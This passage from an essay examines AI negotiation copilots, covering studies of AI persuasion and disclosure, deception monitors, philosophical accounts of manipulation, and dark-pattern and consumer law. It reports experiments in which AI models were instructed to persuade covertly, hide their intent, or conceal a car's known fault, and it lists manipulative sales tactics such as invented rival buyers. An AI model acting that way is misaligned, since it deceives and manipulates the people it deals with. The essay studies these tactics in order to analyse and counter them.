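People can also know they are talking to an AI and still not notice how it is influencing them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five AI models.

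| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

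Detection accuracy is the share of books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Most people noticed no promotion, which counted as a score of zero. When the AI persuaded without labels or instructions to hide the persuasion, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it favored.

The warning and labels made no reliable difference to what people chose. Compared with random choice, the AI increased the selection of sponsored books by about 41 percentage points when it persuaded freely, but by only 21 when it had to hide its intent. When hiding its intent, it tailored its pitch less and described the unsponsored books more fully. This probably explains much of the drop, because the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly.

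People could also swap their book for $1, and about the same share kept it in every group. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels all along. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after the reveal.

The 61.2% figure can't be applied to a salesperson with a copilot. The shoppers had little reason to think of the AI as a seller unless they saw the warning, and they lost little by choosing one popular book over another. The office manager has real money at stake and a rival quote to compare, and knows the salesperson wants the sale.

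The low detection rates probably do apply to live negotiations, because the shoppers could reread every description, while the manager hears each sentence once. The most successful tactics would also suit a copilot, because they need few words. A salesperson can say "They're fine, though some customers find the setup slow" in about three seconds, and the manager can't tell whether the line came from the salesperson or the software.

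### When being told makes a difference

Telling people that an AI is involved does little if they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had a chatbot argue for a policy in conversations with 1,500 UK adults. Opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal that aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

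The book shoppers' warning also revealed an aim, but had much less effect. People may mind being steered towards a policy more than towards a novel. Or learning of the order to conceal may have put them on guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell whether it did, because they disclosed everything together. No salesperson is likely to volunteer an equally full notice, which would be something like "My software says you're short of time and suggests that I hold firm."

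Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the people who saw labels on policy messages believed the labels, but the messages labelled as AI-generated were about as persuasive as the others.

Telling customers that a caller is a machine can sharply reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which works out to about a fifth less than an inexperienced worker sold.

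Disclosure changed what customers did, but it isn't clear that it protected them. They became curt and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as before. Some of them presumably turned down an offer that would have suited them. Customers with some experience of AI reacted less strongly, and people had less of that experience in 2019 than they do now.

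The timing of disclosure also mattered. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), some customers learned about the chatbot only after the conversation or after buying. Late disclosure reduced sales less, which makes it attractive to the seller, but it is much less useful to the buyer. A manager who learns about the copilot at the end of the call has already mentioned Friday and can no longer choose to withhold it.

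None of these experiments tested a person who admits to getting live suggestions. The nearest evidence comes from the 13 experiments in Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma*, in which people had less trust in those who admitted to using AI in their work than in those who said nothing. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output, didn't prevent the loss of trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. A salesperson who expects never to be caught therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and the evidence on noticing suggests that this expectation is often correct.

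The penalty can also cost money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the screen presented each opponent as human or AI. In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf.

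Those players followed the same rules as everyone else and didn't know how the screen described them, so they lost money because of the label alone. An employee who admits to using a copilot in a pay negotiation might get a lower offer for the same arguments. The effect may be smaller when a person is visibly doing the talking, but mandatory disclosure could still hurt the weaker party in some negotiations.

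Showing the counterpart the AI's reasoning would go further than disclosing that an AI is involved. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), where people negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. Seeing some of the AI's reasoning lowered negotiation scores when one side's gain was always the other's loss, but raised them when the candidate cared less about the start date, which left room for a trade. In both versions, candidates who saw the reasoning rated the AI as less truthful and felt they had achieved less.

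These results are tentative. Each version had 58 participants, and only one of its five settings hid the reasoning, so the comparison group was probably about a dozen people. The lower trust doesn't necessarily mean disclosure failed, because a candidate who reads that the AI plans to hold back on salary has good reason to trust it less.

### A monitor for the buyer

A buyer could use software that looks for deception instead of relying on the seller's honesty. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor in simulated sales of a used Nissan, with AI agents as buyer, seller and monitor. The seller was asking $12,600. It knew that the transmission was failing and might cost $6,000 to replace, but its instructions forbade it to say so. A price guide valued such cars at up to $12,540, so this one was worth about $6,500 at most.

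The monitor compared each of the seller's messages with the seller's private reasoning. If a message hid or contradicted what the seller knew, the monitor alerted the buyer before the buyer's next turn. In one pairing, the buyer walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. When the researchers told the seller about the monitor, the buyer walked away from 56%, though the seller still concealed the fault about as often.

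Even in that pairing, the buyer bought the car in 59 of 100 negotiations with the hidden monitor. Prices tended to be lower, but many remained well above what the car was worth. A warning evidently isn't enough for a buyer who doesn't know how to act on it.

The monitor could also read a transcript of the seller's private thoughts, which no human buyer would have. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic design that reads only the conversation. People planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or pushed a brand, and the system displayed a warning when it detected such a tactic.

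People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% of the time with warnings they could dismiss. Half of the unwarned group chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated, compared with 13% of the warned group. Making people write a reply before continuing didn't help more than letting them dismiss the warning. Each group had only 30 people, but the size of the effect is encouraging.

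The warnings worked even though they didn't make people better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged one that the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. A prompt to think again may help buyers who don't recognize the tactic.

### What a warning costs

Every seller in Coffey and colleagues' experiment was hiding the same serious fault, so buyers were nearly always right to walk away at the prices offered. If some sellers were honest, some warnings would be false and some buyers would abandon good cars. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 alerts by hand and found that 10 were wrong, even though every seller was hiding a fault.

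Suppose, with invented figures, that a good purchase is worth $1,000 to the buyer, a bad one costs $5,000, and one seller in ten is hiding a fault. If the monitor prevents an extra 33% of the bad purchases, as in the pairing above, it saves the buyer an average of $165 per negotiation (0.10 × 0.33 × $5,000). Scaring the buyer away from 18% of the good deals would cancel that saving. If only one seller in fifty is hiding a fault, losing a little over 3% of the good deals would cancel it. These figures cover only the buyer's losses, but honest sellers would lose those sales too.

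A monitor that has to judge from words alone could easily exceed those limits. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained software to detect lies in short written statements about weekend plans. The software identified 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

People judging the statements without the software were reluctant to accuse anyone and called only 19% of the statements lies, although they knew that half were. When everyone received the software's verdict, accusations rose to 30%. People who had paid for the verdict called 58% of the statements lies, including 85% of those the software labeled as lies. If they followed it as readily when that label was wrong, they would have accused about 40% of the truthful writers. People who install a monitor may likewise be the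 ones who trust it most, although abandoning a purchase is harder than accusing a stranger in an experiment.

A monitor that checks specific claims would probably do less harm than one that judges whether somebody sounds honest. If the salesperson says the discount expires tonight, the software could show the manager that the same discount was on the vendor's website last month. The manager could then ask about it instead of walking away.

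### Comparing the remedies

The counterpart could be told about the copilot, allowed to refuse it, or given a copilot or defensive monitor of their own. Each measure addresses a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the conversation | Concealment | The gap in skill, and any deceptive tactics |
| Consent | Concealment, and the use of information the counterpart doesn't want to share, such as a reading of their voice | Pressure on people who can't afford to refuse |
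| Equal access | Part of the gap in skill and information | False claims, and differences in how well people use the tools |
| Defensive monitor | Some deceptive tactics | False alarms, and pressure that involves no lie |

Notice is the easiest of these to provide, and the counterpart needs it to use the others sensibly. It has to come early, and it should describe what the copilot does. The manager might take "I use AI in my calls" to mean a note-taker, but would know to be careful about mentioning Friday after hearing "software suggests what I should offer you."

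Consent gives the manager more control, but only if they can realistically refuse. A job applicant who objects to the employer's copilot may worry about seeming difficult, and a manager whose contract is about to end may have no time to find a vendor that doesn't use one. Partial consent might be more practical. The manager could let the copilot give prompts about product facts but not analyze their voice.

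Equal access is appealing because it might make the deal better as well as fairer. In Rana's simulations, executives made larger and more equal gains when both had AI, although Zhu and colleagues found no reliable benefit from giving every player an adviser. Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal ability. In Coffey and colleagues' experiment, the smallest buyer model accepted the larger seller model's car more often than not, even with the monitor's warnings.

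Only the monitor addresses what the salesperson says, and it works best on false claims. If the copilot advises letting the talks run until Thursday evening, the salesperson can do this without saying anything untrue, and a monitor that looks for lies would flag nothing.

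## Where help becomes manipulation

Letting the talks run until Thursday evening involves no lie, so if it wrongs the manager, the obvious explanation is manipulation. So far, that has meant influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. But "bypassing" is hard to define, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. Taken literally, the word is too narrow, since it would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked, but almost nothing that happens in a negotiation. Widening it to any influence that doesn't appeal to reason would include even dressing up for a job interview.

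### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Giving the manager an argument or a discount is persuasion, and leaving the manager with no acceptable alternative is coercion. In both cases the manager understands what is happening. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, or undermines assumptions they can usually rely on. For example, smokers can easily guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to put it there so that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden.

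Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if the influencer intends it to be hidden. Manipulators also tend to exploit a weakness in how people decide and to target particular individuals. Susser and colleagues treat neither as strictly necessary, but they worry more about closely targeted influence because it is likely to work better.

Some manipulation seems to happen in full view, though. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion, and one openly tempts the other, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues reply that the victim knows what is happening and either couldn't resist, which makes the temptation coercion, or could have resisted and gave in for a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it implies that guilt trips and nagging aren't manipulation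 either, and most people would say they are.

Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes the verdict depend on how alert the target is. Under that definition, if a car salesperson appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, no manipulation has occurred. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to succeed. A copilot that suggested the same line to hundreds of salespeople would be part of a manipulative practice, even if some buyers weren't fooled.

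Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A seller can manipulate a truck buyer with true statements, for example by talking about the roof rack whenever the buyer asks about the transmission.

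Whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideal as the influencer sees it. Noggle compares this with lying, since someone who sincerely says something false isn't a liar. The same emotional appeal can therefore be manipulative or innocent. Describing starving children in vivid detail isn't manipulative if the speaker wants the listener to take the children's suffering as seriously as the speaker thinks it deserves.

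This account has difficulty explaining pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of a husband who threatens to hurt himself if his wife doesn't eat the food he has cooked. She may be right to believe him, so he hasn't obviously given her a faulty belief or emotion. Noggle replied in a 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. A buyer who thinks a price is too high but pays it to end an unpleasant call fits this description. But another buyer might reasonably pay $50 more to avoid another half hour of argument. Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this part of the theory may not convince everyone.

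For Klenk, manipulation depends instead on how the influencer chose the method. It is careless influence, which means trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for it. Such reasons may well exist. A parent who tricks a small child into wearing a coat, for example, knows it is cold outside but isn't trying to get the child to see that. For a salesperson, the test is whether they would have used the same line even if it had given the buyer no reason to buy.

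This makes a great deal of ordinary selling manipulative, as Klenk accepts. It even includes a politician who cares nothing about the environment and wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, an example in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that whether it is wrong depends on the norms of the situation. This is coherent, but it means users can't tell whether to ignore a copilot's suggestion just from knowing it is manipulative. They also need to know what buyers and sellers owe each other.

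Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Shlomo Cohen argued in another 2025 book that it has no strict definition and isn't typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026. AI developers who want to measure manipulation can't wait for philosophers to agree. Akbulut and colleagues drew on all three accounts for their experiments, but whether some of a copilot's possible suggestions count as manipulation depends on which account is used.

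### Unfair advantage without manipulation

A deal can also be wrong even if nobody was manipulated. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that it can occur even when both sides freely accept a deal and gain from it. He proposed judging fairness by the price a competitive market would produce, because in such a market neither side can profit from the other's special need.

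Suppose that trucks like the 2006 Toyota 4Runner in the test of the 2019 coach sell for $10,750. A buyer will lose $3,000 of work without a truck by Friday, and no other truck is available until the following week. The buyer's reservation price is therefore $13,750. The seller learns this and asks for $13,500. The buyer fully understands the situation, pays, and is $250 better off than if they had waited. The seller has not lied, but has charged $2,750 more than the market price because the buyer was in trouble.

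Being free to refuse a deal doesn't make every deal fair. An employer who has no duty to create a job still shouldn't offer it in return for a bribe. Wertheimer took seriously the objection that the seller could have kept the truck. That would have left the buyer worse off and nobody would have complained, so it seems odd that helping someone a little could be worse than not helping at all.

The market price is also hard to establish for an unusual truck, or for an employee whose skills only one company needs. Even so, exploitation matters here because a seller with a good estimate of a buyer's reservation price can charge it. Better copilots could make exploitation more common without suggesting anything manipulative. Honesty rules wouldn't prevent this, but competition would, because a buyer who can get a similar truck elsewhere by Friday loses little by mentioning the deadline.

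Exploitation in this sense is different from exploitative coaching, because the buyer who pays $13,500 has been neither deceived nor confused, only unlucky.

### The case that a copilot changes nothing

Bargaining has never been equal, and people accept that. Companies have lawyers, some car buyers bring a mechanic, and a personnel director has negotiated hundreds of salaries. If a friend with twenty years in sales could whisper "ask when the contract ends" without wronging the other party, it is hard to see why the same words from software would be worse.

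Bargainers also expect each other to be selfish and somewhat untruthful. Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968) compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. In Carr's view, the morality of private life doesn't apply to a game whose players all know not to take each other's statements at face value. When a salesperson says "that's my best price", an experienced buyer assumes there is still room to negotiate.

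Some of the later philosophy supports part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can reasonably hold that manipulation is normally wrong but trickery in games isn't wrong at all. Noggle argues that friendship includes an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other, and that strangers have no such agreement. But this removes only one possible reason why manipulating a stranger would be wrong, and Noggle doesn't extend the argument to lying.

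Carr's critics object that poker players have chosen to play and know the rules. Someone selling a late parent's car may not realize that bluffing is expected. Thomas Carson's *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993) defends a narrower rule, under which misstating one's position is usually acceptable only if there is good reason to think the other side is doing it too. Under that rule, a truck seller could bluff a dealer who buys trucks every week, but not a student who has honestly said how much money they have.

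The poker comparison does little to justify using copilots. Carr distinguished bluffing from cheating, such as marking cards. Card rooms also normally require players to play their own hands without advice. They would throw out a player wearing an earpiece connected to software that read the other players' faces, even if everyone at the table was bluffing.

### The case that it changes a great deal

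A buyer who knows how sellers behave can decide not to mention Friday, but can't decide to have a steady voice. The fact that sellers can't help noticing a tense voice doesn't entitle them to install software to search for tension and act on it. Defenders may answer that people have always listened for nerves, and that software only does it more thoroughly. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy weakens this answer. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to push a rival out of the door just before it closes.

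Hidden help also differs from the help that people already accept. When people see a lawyer at the table, they know to be careful. A buyer who can't see the other side's adviser keeps talking as if to one person, and reveals things they would have kept private if they had known about the adviser.

Scale matters too. A seller who notices that lonely people bargain less after a kind word might use this a few times a year, but a company that finds the same pattern in thousands of recorded calls can pass it to every user in one update. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about online platforms, which can watch people, adapt to each of them and reach millions. They give the example of Uber, which urged drivers who were about to stop work to earn a few more dollars first. They judged this not to be manipulative, because the drivers could see the messages and Uber hadn't aimed them at anyone's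 particular weakness. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due.

Finally, the counterpart has few ways to respond. Someone who receives a contract from a lawyer can take it home and show it to another lawyer, but someone on a call has to answer in a few seconds and usually has no software that might warn them. This argument may weaken with time, since some copilots are already cheap. Copilots can also help the weaker side. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who can't openly get what they want.

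The defenders are right about skill and mostly right about bluffing between experienced bargainers. But their comparisons are much weaker when the copilot uses signals the counterpart can't control, or when the counterpart doesn't know the copilot exists.

### Eight suggestions to a truck seller

An example shows where the three accounts disagree. The truck's owner is taking calls from several buyers, with a copilot in an earbud. The owner understands the reason for each suggestion and follows it, hoping for a higher price. The market prices are real, but there is no rival buyer and no spouse who objects. The table shows the result of applying each definition to these cases.

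| The copilot's suggestion | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite market prices | No | No | No |
| Let the buyer name a price first | No | No | On a strict reading |
| Hold firm because the buyer needs the truck by Friday | No | No | No |
| Stop conceding because the buyer's voice tightened | Arguably | No | No |
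| Invent a rival buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say a spouse forbids a lower price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build rapport because the buyer sounds lonely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close now because the buyer has lost track of the figures | Yes | Arguably | Yes |

Citing market prices gives the buyer a reason to pay more that the buyer can check, so it isn't manipulative as long as the seller picks a fair sample. Reading out only the three most expensive listings would be manipulative by Noggle's definition, because it would keep the buyer from considering relevant facts.

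Asking the buyer to name a price first is an open request, and it may even help the buyer, who gets to set the anchor. A strict reading of Klenk's definition might still include it, because the seller wants an answer and probably doesn't care whether the question shows the buyer a reason to answer. Few people would object to the question, so on that reading it seems Klenk would have to call the manipulation harmless.

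Holding firm on price because of the buyer's Friday deadline isn't manipulation under any of the three definitions. The buyer disclosed the deadline, hears a real price, and can work out why the seller won't lower it. If the price is $13,500, the objection is that the seller is exploiting the buyer.

The suggestion based on the buyer's tightened voice also leads the seller to stop lowering the price. The buyer's beliefs are no worse than before, and the buyer still has a real offer to consider. Only the hidden-influence account gives some basis for calling this manipulation, because people usually assume that a seller is responding to what they say and not to software's analysis of how they say it. Even that is debatable, since only the listening is hidden and the buyer can see that the seller is refusing to lower the price. Many people would find this suggestion creepier than the one about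 Friday, but on the other two accounts their objection has to be about privacy or fairness instead of manipulation.

The invented rival and the forbidding spouse are lies, and all three accounts condemn them. Carr's defence covers the spouse better than the rival, and covers "I can't go lower" best, because that claim is about the seller's own limit, which experienced buyers know to discount. The rival is a false claim about the world, and a buyer who believes it may skip having a mechanic inspect the truck. The spouse is also a claim about the seller's limit, but it adds a fictional person the buyer can't bargain with, so it is more believable and harder to answer than a plain refusal. Mentioning a real rival or a spouse's real objection would just give the buyer information.

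The three accounts also agree about the lonely buyer, for different reasons. The influence is hidden because the buyer doesn't know why the seller has become so friendly. Noggle describes someone who sulks so that a friend will give his choice of restaurant more weight than he himself thinks it deserves. A seller who uses friendliness to make bargaining feel rude does something similar. By Klenk's definition, the seller is careless because chatting about the buyer's weekend reveals nothing about whether to buy the truck. A seller who enjoys talking to people and would have asked about the weekend anyway isn't manipulating anyone.

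Suppose the last buyer can no longer remember whether the price includes the roof rack and the tank of gas. The seller notices and says, "So, do we have a deal?" By Noggle's 1996 definition, manipulation means moving people further from the ideal than they already are, and the seller didn't cause this confusion. But Noggle also counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, and the seller is keeping quiet about what the price includes. Under the newer version of the theory, this is more clearly manipulation, because the seller is trying to get the buyer to make a mistake.

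A test from the philosopher Alan Strudler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is easier to use during a call. Strudler argues that a tactic is manipulative if it works only because the other person doesn't know how it works. The seller can ask whether the suggestion would still work if the buyer knew the reason for it. Holding firm over Friday would, because the buyer would still need the truck. The false rival, the strategic friendliness and the rushed closing probably wouldn't. The test isn't perfect, since an ordinary bluff about one's best price also fails it.

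It does help with the software salesperson who lets the talks run until Thursday evening. If the manager knew the delay was deliberate, they would insist on an answer by Wednesday or call another vendor, so the tactic depends on the manager not knowing. The delay is also manipulative on the hidden-influence and careless-influence accounts. Noggle might disagree, because he prefers to call it "maneuvering" when someone changes a person's circumstances but not their beliefs, desires or emotions. But if the salesperson pretends to be waiting for a superior's approval, all three accounts agree again.

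The last four suggestions in the table meet the definition of exploitative coaching, and so does the Thursday delay if it relies on the manager failing to notice the time. The suggestion based on the buyer's tightened voice doesn't, because the voice reveals information about the buyer but isn't a weakness in the buyer's judgement. Ruling out that suggestion would require a separate rule about which signals a copilot may use.

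### Changing one thing at a time

The eight suggestions differ in several ways at once, so it is easier to see what matters in a simpler case. A seller without a copilot has heard the buyer mention Friday and truthfully says that the price is staying at $11,000. This is not manipulation under any of the accounts.

Suppose a copilot now makes the seller more skilled by suggesting a calmer way to say no and a good moment to stop talking. The buyer may end up paying more, but the seller's conduct is no more manipulative on any account of manipulation. This added skill is the weakest ground for complaining about copilots, though it may be the difference that counterparts resent most.

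Now suppose the buyer never mentioned Friday, and the copilot found the deadline in data bought from another company. The seller says the same words and offers the same price. Noggle and Klenk would have no new reason to object, because the source of the information doesn't affect the buyer's beliefs or the reasons the buyer can see. The case becomes doubtful on the hidden-influence account, much like Uber secretly knowing when its drivers' bills are due.

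Concealment also matters mainly to Susser and colleagues. Their objection to the tightened-voice suggestion largely disappears if the seller announces at the start that software will analyse the buyer's voice and help set the price, because the influence is then no longer hidden. But no announcement would excuse the invented rival.

Changing the tactic has the largest effect. If the seller falsely adds that someone else is coming to buy the truck on Thursday, and nothing else changes, the verdict goes from no to yes on all three accounts, with or without a copilot. The other differences still affect how much damage the lie does, since a skilled seller who knows about Friday can choose the lie that will frighten this buyer most.

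### When the speaker doesn't know why a line works

So far the seller has understood each suggestion, but real copilots often give only a few words. Suppose the seller hears "Ask about her weekend" through the earbud, thinks it's a nice idea, and asks. The seller doesn't know that the software chose the line because the buyer's voice resembled those of earlier buyers who stopped bargaining after some friendly conversation. The buyer enjoys the chat and pays $400 more than she otherwise would have.

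By Noggle's 1996 definition, the seller didn't manipulate the buyer, because the seller was sincere and wasn't trying to lead her astray. The engineers may not have intended to either, since they told the system to raise prices and it found this method without them. If manipulation requires a person who intends to lead someone astray, it seems nobody manipulated the buyer, although the same thing happened to her as in the table.

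One of Noggle's reasons for the definition makes this result awkward. He argued that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and that the speaker is normally best placed to know. But a speaker using a copilot may be less able to tell than anyone else involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to the problem that manipulation seems to require intention, which software may lack. One is to drop the requirement. Another is to say that software manipulates only in a looser sense of the word. A third is to hold designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent their system from influencing people in manipulative ways. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it is enough for manipulation, even without a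 plan to mislead.

Klenk's account fits this situation best. A system that picks the line most likely to raise the price does so whether or not the line gives the buyer a reason. The 2019 coach's selector worked this way. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which is almost a technical description of that selector. Even in the first row of the table, if the copilot suggests market prices only because they work, the company that built it is careless by Klenk's definition, although the buyer has no cause for complaint.

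A seller is also careless, and so fits Klenk's definition, if they repeat whatever comes through the earbud without considering whether it is true or why it might work. The seller and the maker can therefore both be responsible, though not necessarily equally.

Responsibility can reasonably be divided by what each party could have known and changed. The seller knows whether there is another buyer, so the seller is responsible for saying that there is, even if the copilot wrote the sentence. The company that makes the copilot is also responsible if it could have expected its product to write such things. The seller has almost no way to discover the problem with the question about the weekend, because each conversation looks friendly and harmless. The pattern appears only across many calls, which only the company can see. An employer that chooses the copilot, turns on voice analysis and pays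 staff by the size of each sale is also partly responsible, especially if employees can't safely ignore the suggestions.

Sellers and companies have less excuse for not knowing how the AI affects customers the longer they use it. If a seller notices after fifty calls that the earbud suggests small talk mainly with people who seem to be on their own, the seller has a reason to ask why. A company that never checks which customers pay more, or which suggestions caused it, can't claim that it couldn't have foreseen the result.

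The copilot could also give its reasons. If it told the seller through the earbud, "She sounds lonely, so keep chatting and she'll bargain less", the seller would know enough to be fully responsible for following the advice. Some sellers would still follow it, but others would be too embarrassed to ask about the buyer's weekend just to make her bargain less.

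## Dark-pattern and manipulation law

Several laws in Europe and the United States ban manipulation or deception in selling. Lawmakers wrote some for websites and apps, and many protect only people shopping for themselves. The office manager in the software example is buying for a firm, so most European consumer law doesn't apply to that call.

### Laws about screens

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website designs that trick people. In the best-known case about such designs, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The FTC had accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to add a clear button for declining Prime, and it can't label the button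 "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell online subscriptions to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek penalties and refunds if a company skips any of these steps. The law suited the Prime case, but it doesn't help someone who buys one truck from a person over the phone.

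California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The law binds larger businesses that handle Californians' personal data, and any consent they obtain through a dark pattern is invalid. State regulators can fine them, but customers generally can't sue over it. The rule might cover a seller who uses a confusing button to get a buyer to accept voice analysis, but not one who lies aloud, because a spoken lie isn't a user interface.

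In the EU, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously distorts their choices. The smallest platforms are exempt. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and users can claim compensation for losses. But the article does not apply to conduct that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers.

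Only the user sees a copilot's interface, and the user isn't the one being misled. The article could still matter if a marketplace built a copilot into its own chat. If that copilot told sellers to mention an invented rival, the marketplace would arguably be running its interface in a way that deceives buyers, who are also its users. Where the seller is a business and the buyer a consumer, the carve-out would probably apply, and the older law on unfair practices would govern instead.

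The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that sells to consumers through an interface. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and it isn't law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

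The proposal would also blacklist ten dark patterns, making them illegal in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the list because regulators have struggled to prove unfairness case by case. The list includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The proposal would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026).

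If a salesperson shares a screen showing a fake countdown during a video call, the new interface rule would probably cover it. But if the salesperson just says that time is running out, only the rules on what sellers say can apply. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, criticize a related gap, which is that the Commission could add new digital practices to the blacklist by itself but not offline ones. If copilots spread a new spoken trick, banning it outright might take a new law.

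### Rules about what sellers say

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is much more useful against a copilot's suggestions because it isn't limited to what appears on a screen. It binds traders and anyone acting on their behalf, so it covers a salesperson who repeats an AI's words. It doesn't cover pay talks or supplier contracts because it protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession.

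The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer about something like a product's price or availability, and is likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. True statements can also mislead if the trader presents them deceptively. The authorities don't have to prove that a particular buyer changed their mind.

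The directive also blacklists some practices without requiring proof of a likely effect. One is falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. That covers a false "the discount expires tonight", and it seems to cover a dealer who falsely says that another buyer is coming for the truck at five o'clock.

Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence here means using a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. In a 2019 case about the phone company Orange Polska, the EU's Court of Justice held that making customers sign a contract while a courier waited wasn't aggressive in itself. It could become aggressive if the courier added pressure, for example by saying that the terms would be worse if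 the customer delayed.

Letting the talks run until Thursday evening would be hard to fit under either heading, even if the manager were a consumer. The salesperson has said nothing false and may have no power over the manager beyond knowing the date. The authorities can consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A software contract ending on Friday is probably not serious enough.

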